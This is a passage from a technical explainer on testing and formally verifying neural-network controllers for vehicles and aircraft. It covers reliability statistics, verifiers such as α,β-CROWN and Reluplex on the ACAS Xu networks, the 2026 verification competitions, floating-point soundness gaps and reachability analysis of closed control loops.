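Every calculation so far assumes that operating conditions will resemble test conditions. Suppose a policy fails once in 10 million miles on dry roads and once in 100,000 miles on snow. In a city where snow covers the roads for 0.1 percent of the miles driven, it fails about once in 9 million miles. In a city where the share is 20 percent, the same policy fails about once in 480,000 miles. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure applies only to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. The separate results for Phoenix and San Francisco suggest that this caution still applies.

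The trials must also be independent. If the network is frozen, thirty firings on the same range in the same weather are closer to one trial repeated 30 times than to 30 independent trials. Successive miles on one road are also correlated, though less strongly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative Bayesian method to correlated trials and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number spread out.

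An opponent breaks the statistics completely. A failure rate is an average over situations, each weighted by how often it occurs:

failure rate = Σ P(situation) × P(failure | situation)

In traffic, weather, roads and other people's habits determine how often each situation occurs. In war, the enemy also influences this and will look for the situations where the policy does worst. A policy that fails in one situation out of a million has a very low average failure rate, but it fails every time if the enemy can find that situation and bring it about. Testing a weapon against passive targets without a failure therefore bounds its failure rate only against passive targets. Random tests are also unlikely to find a hidden trigger that somebody planted in the training data.

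### When the policy is retrained

Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free miles starts again after retraining. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Developers understandably object that a new version is usually better than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini answer that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad repair can do, and that the way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the new version for a long time.

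Trends across versions can help with planning. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted eight reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's early road tests, in which human drivers had to take control 528 times. After correcting the models for their past errors, they estimated a median distance to the next takeover of 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They advise against using such models for rare, serious failures, because the latest update may have broken the trend and this would not show in the model until the next failure.

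Regulators have to decide how much of the evidence from earlier versions should count toward an updated one. If none counted, a developer that released a new version every month would never have more than a month of evidence about the version on the road. Waymo's cars have recently driven about 17 million miles a month. Even with no deaths in that distance, the upper limit on the fatality rate would be roughly 16 times the human average.

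## What can be proved about the network on its own?

A test shows what a network does at one input, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The statement to prove is short. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, show that

N(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

where N is the function the network computes. For the lane keeper with 4,417 parameters, X might contain every position within half a metre of the lane's centre and every heading within two degrees of the lane's direction. Y might contain every steering angle of at most five degrees.

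Verifiers, the programs that attempt such proofs, mostly look for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If a verifier finds one, the property is false and engineers have a failure to study. If it shows that none exists, the property is true. Often it runs out of time before it can do either. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it can prove every true property.

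### Adversarial inputs

A very small change to an input can make a neural network respond wrongly, even if it handled the original correctly. An adversarial input is one that someone has changed in this way to cause an error. With images, the change is often too small for a person to notice.

Random tests are likely to miss such inputs if they make up only a tiny part of X. An attacker does better by calculating which small change moves the output fastest in the wrong direction, taking a step that way, and repeating. Testers can run the same search, but it can also miss failures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. One set of 60 problems included counterexamples designed to be hard for this search to find. A baseline tool that relied on the search found none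 of them, while the contest's winner found 45.

### Bounding the output

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how a proof works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

One of the two terms is always zero, so y is the distance of x from zero, and its true range is [0, 1]. Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 1.5. A verifier cannot try every x, so it calculates with ranges. If x lies in [−1, 1], then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], and adding these ranges gives [0, 2] for y. This method, called interval arithmetic, cannot prove that y ≤ 1.5 because it ignores that both neurons receive the same x and so can't both output 1.

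The range [0, 2] is an over-approximation, which contains every value y can take and some that it cannot. If the computed range fits inside Y, the true range does too. If the computed range doesn't fit, the true range may or may not fit. In a deep network, the excess width from each layer carries into the next, and the ranges can become too wide to be useful.

Splitting the problem restores the missing information. For x in [−1, 0], the first neuron is off and the second lies in [0, 1], so y is at most 1. The same holds for x in [0, 1] with the neurons swapped. The two halves cover X, so the property is proved. Branch-and-bound repeats this step. It bounds each piece, discards the pieces that pass and splits the rest again. Splitting on the inputs works well for a lane keeper with only two. An image has thousands of inputs, so verifiers often split on a neuron instead, treating the cases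 where it is on and off separately.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron with a straight line rather than a fixed range. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, so this proves the property without any splitting.

Straight lines are not always enough. The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) works like a limiter on a steering command. It returns x between 0 and 0.5 and stays at the nearer limit outside that range, so its maximum is 0.5. Since the second neuron has a minus sign, an upper bound on y needs a line below that neuron's graph. Any line α(x − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 will do:

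y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side reaches 1 with α = 0 and 1.5 with α = 1. The best choice, α = 0.5, lowers the bound to 0.75, which is still too loose to prove that y ≤ 0.6. Splitting the input range at x = 0 solves this. For negative x, both neurons are off and y is zero. For positive x, the first neuron returns x, and α = 1 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

### How α,β-CROWN works

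The winner of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that it first turns the property into the form F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. It then replaces each nonlinear step in F with a line below and a line above, and combines these into one bound for the whole calculation:

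F(x) ≥ a·x + b

The minimum of the right-hand side over a box is easy to find. Each input goes to its lower limit if its coefficient in a is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative. If the minimum is above zero, the property holds throughout the box. Otherwise the program splits the problem and tries again, because the lines fit more tightly on smaller pieces. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once, which accounts for much of the tool's speed.

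The α in the name refers to adjustable slopes, like the one in the limiter example, that the program tunes to raise the lower bound. The β refers to multipliers that bring the result of a split into the bound. On the branch where a neuron's input z is at least zero, F(x) is at least F(x) − βz for any β ≥ 0. Any lower bound on F(x) − βz is therefore also a lower bound on F(x), and the program searches for the β that makes this bound highest.

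### Exact encodings and NP-completeness

If a verifier knew which neurons were on and which were off, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, and standard linear programming could settle the question. Exact methods therefore add the on/off choice to the equations. In mixed-integer programming, a neuron with input z between l and u (with l negative and u positive) and output h gets a variable d that can only be 0 or 1:

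h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ud, h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

Setting d = 1 forces h = z, and setting d = 0 forces h = 0. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) expresses the same choice in logic, as either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0. An SMT solver combines reasoning about such alternatives with arithmetic. With n neurons, there may be 2ⁿ combinations to rule out, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, show that this difficulty is not just a weakness of current solvers. They prove that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete by turning a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each of the form "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can evaluate a clause:

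clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

Each clause's result is 1 if at least one of its three terms is true, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these results, and the verifier must determine whether that sum can reach the number of clauses. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, along with every other problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

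This result concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. The contest used the construction to check the verifiers, testing them on 100 networks built from puzzles whose answers the designers knew. Four tools solved all 100, and another got 14 wrong.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on which way to turn to avoid collisions. It is a version of the planned successor to the collision warning system on large commercial aircraft. Its developers worked out the best advice for each situation beforehand and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that certified avionics might not have enough memory for it. They trained a neural network to reproduce the table. To make each lookup faster, they later replaced that network with 45 smaller ones, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

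The table depends on seven quantities. For two of them, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, the developers picked a few fixed values and trained a separate network for each combination. The other five are the networks' inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing and heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers and scores five possible outputs, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the output with the lowest score.

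A table has a finite number of entries, and a network also gives advice for inputs that fall between them. Testers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work, but Katz and colleagues considered this not enough to show that a network never gave faulty advice.

The verifier Reluplex extends the simplex method of linear programming. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and temporarily lets them violate the ReLU relation. For example, to check whether the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) can produce a y between 0.5 and 1 from an x between 0 and 1, Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and raises y to 0.5. One hidden neuron must then output 0.5, but its input is still 0, so Reluplex raises that input and x to 0.5. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it several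 times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons often determined the state of the rest.

On eight simple test questions, Reluplex needed between 2 and 93 seconds each. Gurobi, a leading commercial optimiser, answered three of them within four hours, and four general SMT solvers managed two at most. The main results were:

| Property | Networks tried | Result | Time for the answers |
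|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
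| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 for each | All proved | 83 hours |

The refutation in the sixth row exposed a real fault, an input for which the network and the table gave different advice. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

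Katz and colleagues also searched for adversarial inputs around five arbitrary points. At three of them, they proved that changing each input by up to 0.1 could not alter the advice, although one of these proofs took four hours. At the other two, changes of up to 0.05 could alter the advice, but changes of up to 0.025 could not.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Checking the same ten properties is now routine. The 2026 contest tested 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, proving that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since all three tools ran on graphics processors.

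Thirteen tools took part in the main contest in 2026, which had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 main sets the year before. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 2026 problems, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

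The 94 percent doesn't mean that a verifier would succeed on 94 percent of the networks engineers might bring to it. Participants proposed many of the problems themselves and voted on which to include, and some designers removed the easy ones. Results for individual sets are more informative:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Most solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
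| Aircraft taxiing controller with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 178 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 (another tool's 200 is unconfirmed) |
| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 36, all counterexamples |

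The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Tools solved every problem for the largest network but did poorly on transformers nearly two thousand times smaller. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons could be either on or off within X, and on how well straight lines fit the network's other operations. The taxiing controller steers from camera images, but its designers attached an image generator to it, so the combined network has only four inputs. The resulting proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include everything a real camera would see.

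The set X can also be very small. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the problems cover camera movements of around ten micrometres or a four-thousandth of a degree. The best tools solved 99 of 100 problems, but this is weak evidence about a camera on a vibrating vehicle.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this usually makes them somewhat less accurate. One classifier for small colour photographs was trained to withstand changes of up to 2 steps on a pixel's 255-step brightness scale. It labelled 84 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66 percent. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 percent. Even with 1,000 seconds for each image, the verifier left 5 percent of 60,000 cases across six such networks unresolved. In the contest, which used a sample weighted towards the hard cases,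 the best tool solved 38 of 60.

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. The contest gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, mostly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The winner gave one, and Vibecheck gave none.

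Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the next best tool had 123. The designers of the problem set had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. It seems reasonable for a regulator to want this too.

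### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most verifiers' proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give examples in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but in single precision it is 0, because the format has too few digits to store 2²⁴ + 1. The order of operations can also change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1.

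Rounding can cause errors in the verifier. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard describe an efficient way to find cases where a verifier has wrongly declared a network safe, and they found such cases for two verifiers.

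Szász and colleagues argue that careful arithmetic in the verifier is not enough, because the deployed program computes a different function from the one in the proof. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so a network with frozen weights can give slightly different outputs for the same input unless its developers fix the order of operations. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave properly in exact arithmetic but change their behaviour under a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested missed the change. Unlike Jia and Rinard's earlier attack, theirs does not require the verifier and the deployed program to use different precision.

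If nobody has tampered with the network, rounding normally shifts its output very slightly, so a property proved with a comfortable margin will probably still hold. The risk is greater when the network comes from a supplier the buyer has no reason to trust.

There are ways to narrow the gap. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic bounds the deployed result if the verifier knows which orders of operations produce the extremes. A flight computer that always adds numbers in one fixed order should meet this condition more easily than a graphics processor. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on its rounding error, as a way to get proofs that hold for the deployed program. Later work on the problem includes *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), which concerns methods that limit how fast a network's output can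 change.

The contest changed its rules in 2026 for a related reason. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. The organisers now run each counterexample in one fixed version of the software and allow no tolerance on its inputs. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still give different results in another implementation.

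### What such a proof omits

A proof does not show that engineers chose the right property. Reluplex refuted one of the ACAS Xu properties on 35 networks, but the developers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The property had not allowed for the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, which means that a network that has just advised a turn may keep advising it after the intruder is far away. For camera images, the right property is hard even to write down, because nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Verifiers usually prove instead that small changes to one image do not alter the network's answer, which does not show that the original answer was correct.

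The proofs also cover single decisions rather than motion over time. Katz and colleagues left for future work whether following the advice avoids a collision. The answer depends on how quickly the aircraft turn and what the intruder does, so it requires a model of the aircraft as well as the network. Some of the same tools can include such a model, as α,β-CROWN does when it checks proofs of stability.

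## What can be proved about the whole vehicle in motion?

A proof about the lane keeper's individual decisions does not show that the car stays in its lane. Reachability analysis therefore covers all possible trajectories together. It starts from a set of possible states and computes, for each later moment, a set containing every state the car could be in at that moment. If none of these sets overlaps the forbidden region, no trajectory enters it.

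### Pushing a set around the loop

The calculation repeats two steps. The verifier takes a box of states and bounds the actions the network could choose anywhere in it, using the same methods as for a network on its own. It then puts the states and actions through the plant equations to get a set of states for the next moment. If the lane keeper decides ten times a second, verifying a ten-second drive takes 100 rounds.

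Each round adds some over-approximation, and the next round starts from the enlarged set. A plant with a single state variable shows how badly this can go:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −0.5x(t)

Suppose x starts anywhere in [−1, 1]. The controller halves the state at every step, so after ten steps the true set is about ±0.001. A verifier that treats x and u as independent computes a range of [−0.5, 0.5] for u and adds it to the range of x, which gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. The computed range grows by half at each step and reaches about ±58 after ten. It is too wide because the sum includes impossible pairs such as x = 1 and u = 0.5, when the controller outputs u = −0.5 at x = 1.

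Splitting the starting set reduces the excess, but only in proportion to the number of pieces. Reducing the excess after ten steps to about 0.01 would take nearly 6,000 pieces. With four state variables, each split that finely, it would take about 10¹⁵.

### Keeping the dependence between state and action

The better remedy is to track how each quantity depends on the starting state. A Taylor model does this by writing each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. If the starting state is s, the action is −0.5s and the next state is s − 0.5s = 0.5s. After ten steps the state is s/1024, which is exact.

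A real network is nonlinear, so the verifier encloses it between two lines, for instance u = −0.5x ± 0.01. In a simple Taylor model, the 0.01 goes into the leftover interval, which does not record where the error came from. An interval of ±r therefore becomes ±(1.5r + 0.01) at the next step. It reaches ±1.13 after ten steps, by which time the polynomial part has shrunk almost to zero.

Polynomial zonotopes avoid this by giving each new error a symbol of its own:

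x(1) = 0.5s + 0.01r₁

x(2) = 0.25s + 0.005r₁ + 0.01r₂

Each r can be anything between −1 and 1. The controller now halves old errors along with the state, and the set after ten steps is about ±0.021. But the symbols accumulate, so a tool has to merge the small ones into a box occasionally, which loses some of the dependence. Some tools based on Taylor models also track their leftover intervals symbolically.

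Both methods use polynomials because vehicle motion is nonlinear. A car with speed v and heading ψ moves sideways at v sin ψ, and for headings within 0.1 radians of zero, the polynomial ψ − ψ³/6 matches sin ψ to within a ten-millionth. Cubic terms allow the computed set to curve as the true set does.

### The 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the eighth round of a friendly annual competition for closed-loop verifiers. Four tools tried 12 benchmarks. Five tools took part the year before, when the benchmarks were the same, according to *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). No network had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so all were much smaller than the image classifiers that verifiers can handle in isolation. The specifications covered between 0.4 and 40 seconds of motion.

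CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich that uses polynomial zonotopes, attempted 23 problems across the 12 benchmarks. It proved 14, refuted 7 and left 2 undecided. CORA first runs random simulations. If one breaks the specification, CORA encloses that run in a reachable set, because ordinary simulations have numerical errors. If none does, it attempts a proof.

In the cruise-control benchmark, a car travelling at about 30 metres per second is 79 to 100 metres behind another when the leading car suddenly brakes. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the follower's acceleration every tenth of a second. The gap must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel, or about 52 metres at the starting speed. CORA proved this in 3.2 seconds for every starting state in the given ranges. The proof covers one strength of braking and the five seconds after it begins, and a proof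 without a time limit needs a different method.

In the spacecraft-docking benchmark, the permitted speed falls as the craft approaches its target. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew too fast for the tool to determine whether the craft would stay within the limit. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved speed limit. The starting set also leaves very little margin, since it includes a speed of 0.396 metres per second and the limit at the corner nearest the target is 0.403. JuliaReach, another of the tools, proved that the craft stays within the limit when the range of starting velocities was halved.

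In the cart-pole benchmark, a controller balances a pole upright on a cart. It must bring the system almost to rest within eight seconds and keep it there for two more, acting every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in all. CORA verified this only after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40 percent, which left 2.6 percent of the original volume of starting states.

In the navigation benchmark, a robot must reach a goal region at six seconds without entering a square obstacle, which is a reach-avoid property. The designers trained one network with standard reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of uncertain states instead of single points. CORA proved the second network correct in 2.3 seconds but took 412 seconds for the first, because it had to split the starting set repeatedly. Both controllers work, but one is much faster to verify, so a developer who wants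 a proof has good reason to consider verification before training.

However, labeling a controller "robust" does not guarantee that it meets its specification. In the double-pendulum benchmark, three tools showed that the "more robust" controller violates its specification, while two proved that the "less robust" one meets a different, looser specification.

### How the tools compare

CROWN-Reach combines the linear network bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, and the fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes. A selection of their results shows that no tool was best throughout:

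| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s | Proved, 0.1 s |
| Navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s | Proved, 33 s |
| Navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved | – |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds altitude | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Undecided | – |
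| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Undecided | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s | – |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | – | Undecided | – |
| Cart-pole | Proved for smaller set, 227 s | Undecided | – | – |

CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of the six variables whose starting values vary. CORA had an advantage on the quadrotor but not on the double pendulum, where CROWN-Reach succeeded with 225 pieces.

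The times for immrax are not strictly comparable with the others because it analyses a slightly different system. In the benchmarks, the controller samples the state at intervals and holds its command in between, whereas immrax assumes that the network responds continuously. This difference reversed the result for the single pendulum. The other three tools proved that the sampled controller brings the pendulum into the safe range within half a second, but immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late under continuous feedback. A flight computer samples and holds, so a proof that assumes continuous feedback could miss a fault caused by the delay between samples.

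### VerticalCAS and the pilot's response

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. It consists of nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and gives new advice every second. When a reachable set straddles the boundary between two advisories, a verifier must follow both or show that only one is possible.

In the benchmark, the aircraft flies between 129 and 133 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. An advisory still leaves the pilot some choice, such as how hard to pull up, and the specification covers every permitted choice. With three options a second there could be up to 59,049 sequences, so the tools fixed a rule for the pilot instead. Under the "middle" rule the pilot always takes the middle option, and under the "worst" rule the one that brings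 the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight verdicts:

| Starting descent | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |

The verdicts at 22.5 feet per second are easy to reproduce by hand, assuming VerticalCAS immediately tells the pilot to stop descending. The permitted upward accelerations then range from a quarter to a third of gravity. With the middle value, a gap of 129 feet shrinks to 111 and then 103 feet before it widens again, and the system passes. With the gentlest pull-up, which is 1.3 feet per second squared weaker, the gap shrinks to 111, 100.1 and then 97.7 feet, and the system fails.

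At 28.5 feet per second, the hardest permitted pull-up leaves a gap of at most 97.5 feet after two seconds. No advice could meet the requirement from there, so this violation isn't evidence against the networks. The requirement also ignores horizontal distance. The aircraft start 25 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a violation means they came close in altitude too early, not that they nearly collided.

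Even the "worst" rule may not produce the worst case, because it chooses the most dangerous response for the current second, and a different response could lead to an altitude where VerticalCAS gives worse advice. A proof under this rule therefore does not establish the original specification, which covers all pilots who follow the rules.

### Working backwards from a collision

A verifier can also work backwards from a collision to find the earlier states that lead to it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that can reach a target under at least one disturbance from those that will reach it under every disturbance. Proving safety requires showing that no starting state can reach a collision, and proving arrival requires showing that every starting state will reach the goal whatever the disturbance. The difficult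 part is running a network backwards, because very different inputs can produce the same action.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether following the ACAS Xu networks' advice avoids a collision, a question the Reluplex proofs had left open. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid so that every state in a grid cell receives the same advice, which a program can find by running the network once per cell. They then worked backward from collision states to find the cells from which the aircraft could reach a collision.

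Where the analysis could not rule out a collision, Bak and Tran made the grid finer. They eventually found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also let the aircraft collide. The analysis assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight, so sensor errors or a slow pilot cannot explain these failures. The result applies to an early research prototype and does not show that any version in service is unsafe.

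### When the controller misjudges its position

Most of the competition's proofs assume that the network receives the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, drop that assumption. They also work backwards on a grid, but store a safety margin at each grid point. If l(x) is the distance from state x to the nearest failure, and negative inside the failure region, the margin follows from a rule of roughly this form:

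V(x, t) = min{ l(x), min over errors e of V(next state, t+1) }

The calculation starts at the final moment, where V equals l, and works backward one step at a time. At each step it assumes the most harmful sensor error. Any state with V at or below zero is potentially unsafe.

Lin and colleagues' first example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway with a camera on its wing. A network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it strays ten metres from the centreline. They measured the network's errors on simulated images and set bounds to cover a chosen share of them. With bounds covering 99.68 percent of the errors, they proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With bounds covering 99.7 percent, the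 same controller did not pass, but controllers with different gains did.

The remaining 0.32 percent is not negligible. If an aircraft took one independent reading a second, it would have about a 6 percent chance of at least one error outside the bounds in 20 seconds. One such error might do no harm, but the proof no longer applies once it occurs.

The second example is a lunar rover whose position error grows by up to ten centimetres a second while its headlights are off. One of its controllers plans on a grid, and a network imitates that controller. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 trajectories of the planning controller from each grid state, with random errors. The simulations missed many states that the worst-case method found unsafe, because random errors tend to cancel out, while the dangerous ones push the rover in the same direction for several seconds. From the worst-case results,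 the team worked out how long the rover can drive safely in the dark and wrote a rule that switches the lights on only when necessary.

NNV, a verifier that propagates sets, gave estimates of the unsafe region that were between 1.9 and 3.2 times as large as the grid method's, and the ratio grew with the length of the drive. NNV fitted a new box around the set at every step, and each box added a little empty space, as in the example that grew to ±58. The grid method is limited by the number of points it needs, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points, and the quadrotor's twelve would need 10²⁴.

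### Replacing the camera with a learned model

Lin and colleagues put bounds on the combined errors of the camera and its network, without modelling the images. To follow individual images through the loop, a verifier needs a function that takes the vehicle's state and returns the pixels. No equation does this for a real scene, because the image also depends on light, weather and every object in view. Researchers therefore train another network to generate the images, and verify the loop with that network in place of the camera.

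*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how Sydney Katz and colleagues did this for aircraft taxiing in 2022. The controller used Tiny TaxiNet, a small network that reads images of 8 by 16 pixels. Katz's team trained an image generator, a generative adversarial network (GAN), on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane. A GAN learns by trying to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the originals. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's position and heading and two noise values, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. The team joined the generator to Tiny TaxiNet to form a single network with only four inputs. They then divided the starting positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells and checked the cells with standard tools.

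The noise values have no physical meaning, so a proof for all values between −0.8 and 0.8 does not correspond to any known range of weather or light. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, add that the noise produces a far wider range of images than the camera does, which makes the reachable sets too large. Their model has no noise input and draws exactly one image for each state, and its training emphasises the pixels that affect the controller's actions. On four simulated tasks, the reachable sets were on average between 2 and 637 times smaller than with a GAN.

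Images were still the main source of excess. Geng and colleagues compared each computed set with the spread of 4,096 simulated trajectories, and attributed between 67 and 78 percent of the excess to the image model and the controller, and the rest to the plant equations. The share from the image model and controller was larger for larger starting sets. The team therefore splits a set along whichever variable most changes the controller's actions over the whole run. For a cart-pole, this is often the cart's speed, which is not visible in a single image but affects where the cart appears in later ones. Within a fixed time, splitting this way reduced the undecided part of the starting set from 22 to 8 percent. For a braking car with four uncertain quantities, 56 percent stayed undecided.

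A model that generates one image per state gives tighter sets partly because it leaves out real variation, so a proof based on it covers one kind of light and no glare. Akinwande and colleagues restore the variation with inputs for physical quantities such as lighting, so a range of input values corresponds to a range of conditions.

### Emergency braking from images

Akinwande and colleagues ran their verifier on a car that must stop before reaching a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a second sets the brakes 20 times a second. They divided the starting states, which cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells.

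With a greyscale GAN as the camera, the analysis proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the remaining 3,464. An earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak had left 3,868 cells undecided. The complete analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of it on those cells. More than half of the proofs came from working backwards from the collision.

The networks can be at fault for failures in only a small share of the cells. At full braking the modelled car slows by 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. In roughly 32 percent of the starting states, no controller could stop it in time. The verifier found failures in 35 percent of the cells, and it counts a whole cell as failed if any state in it fails.

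For the colour version, the team used its own image model with physical inputs. After 550 hours, it had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. Nearly all the rest had yet to be analysed. This result depends on a simpler distance-estimating network than the one in the original benchmark. In about ten hours, the verifier could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with the original. However, the simpler network's distance estimates had an average error of 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the original.

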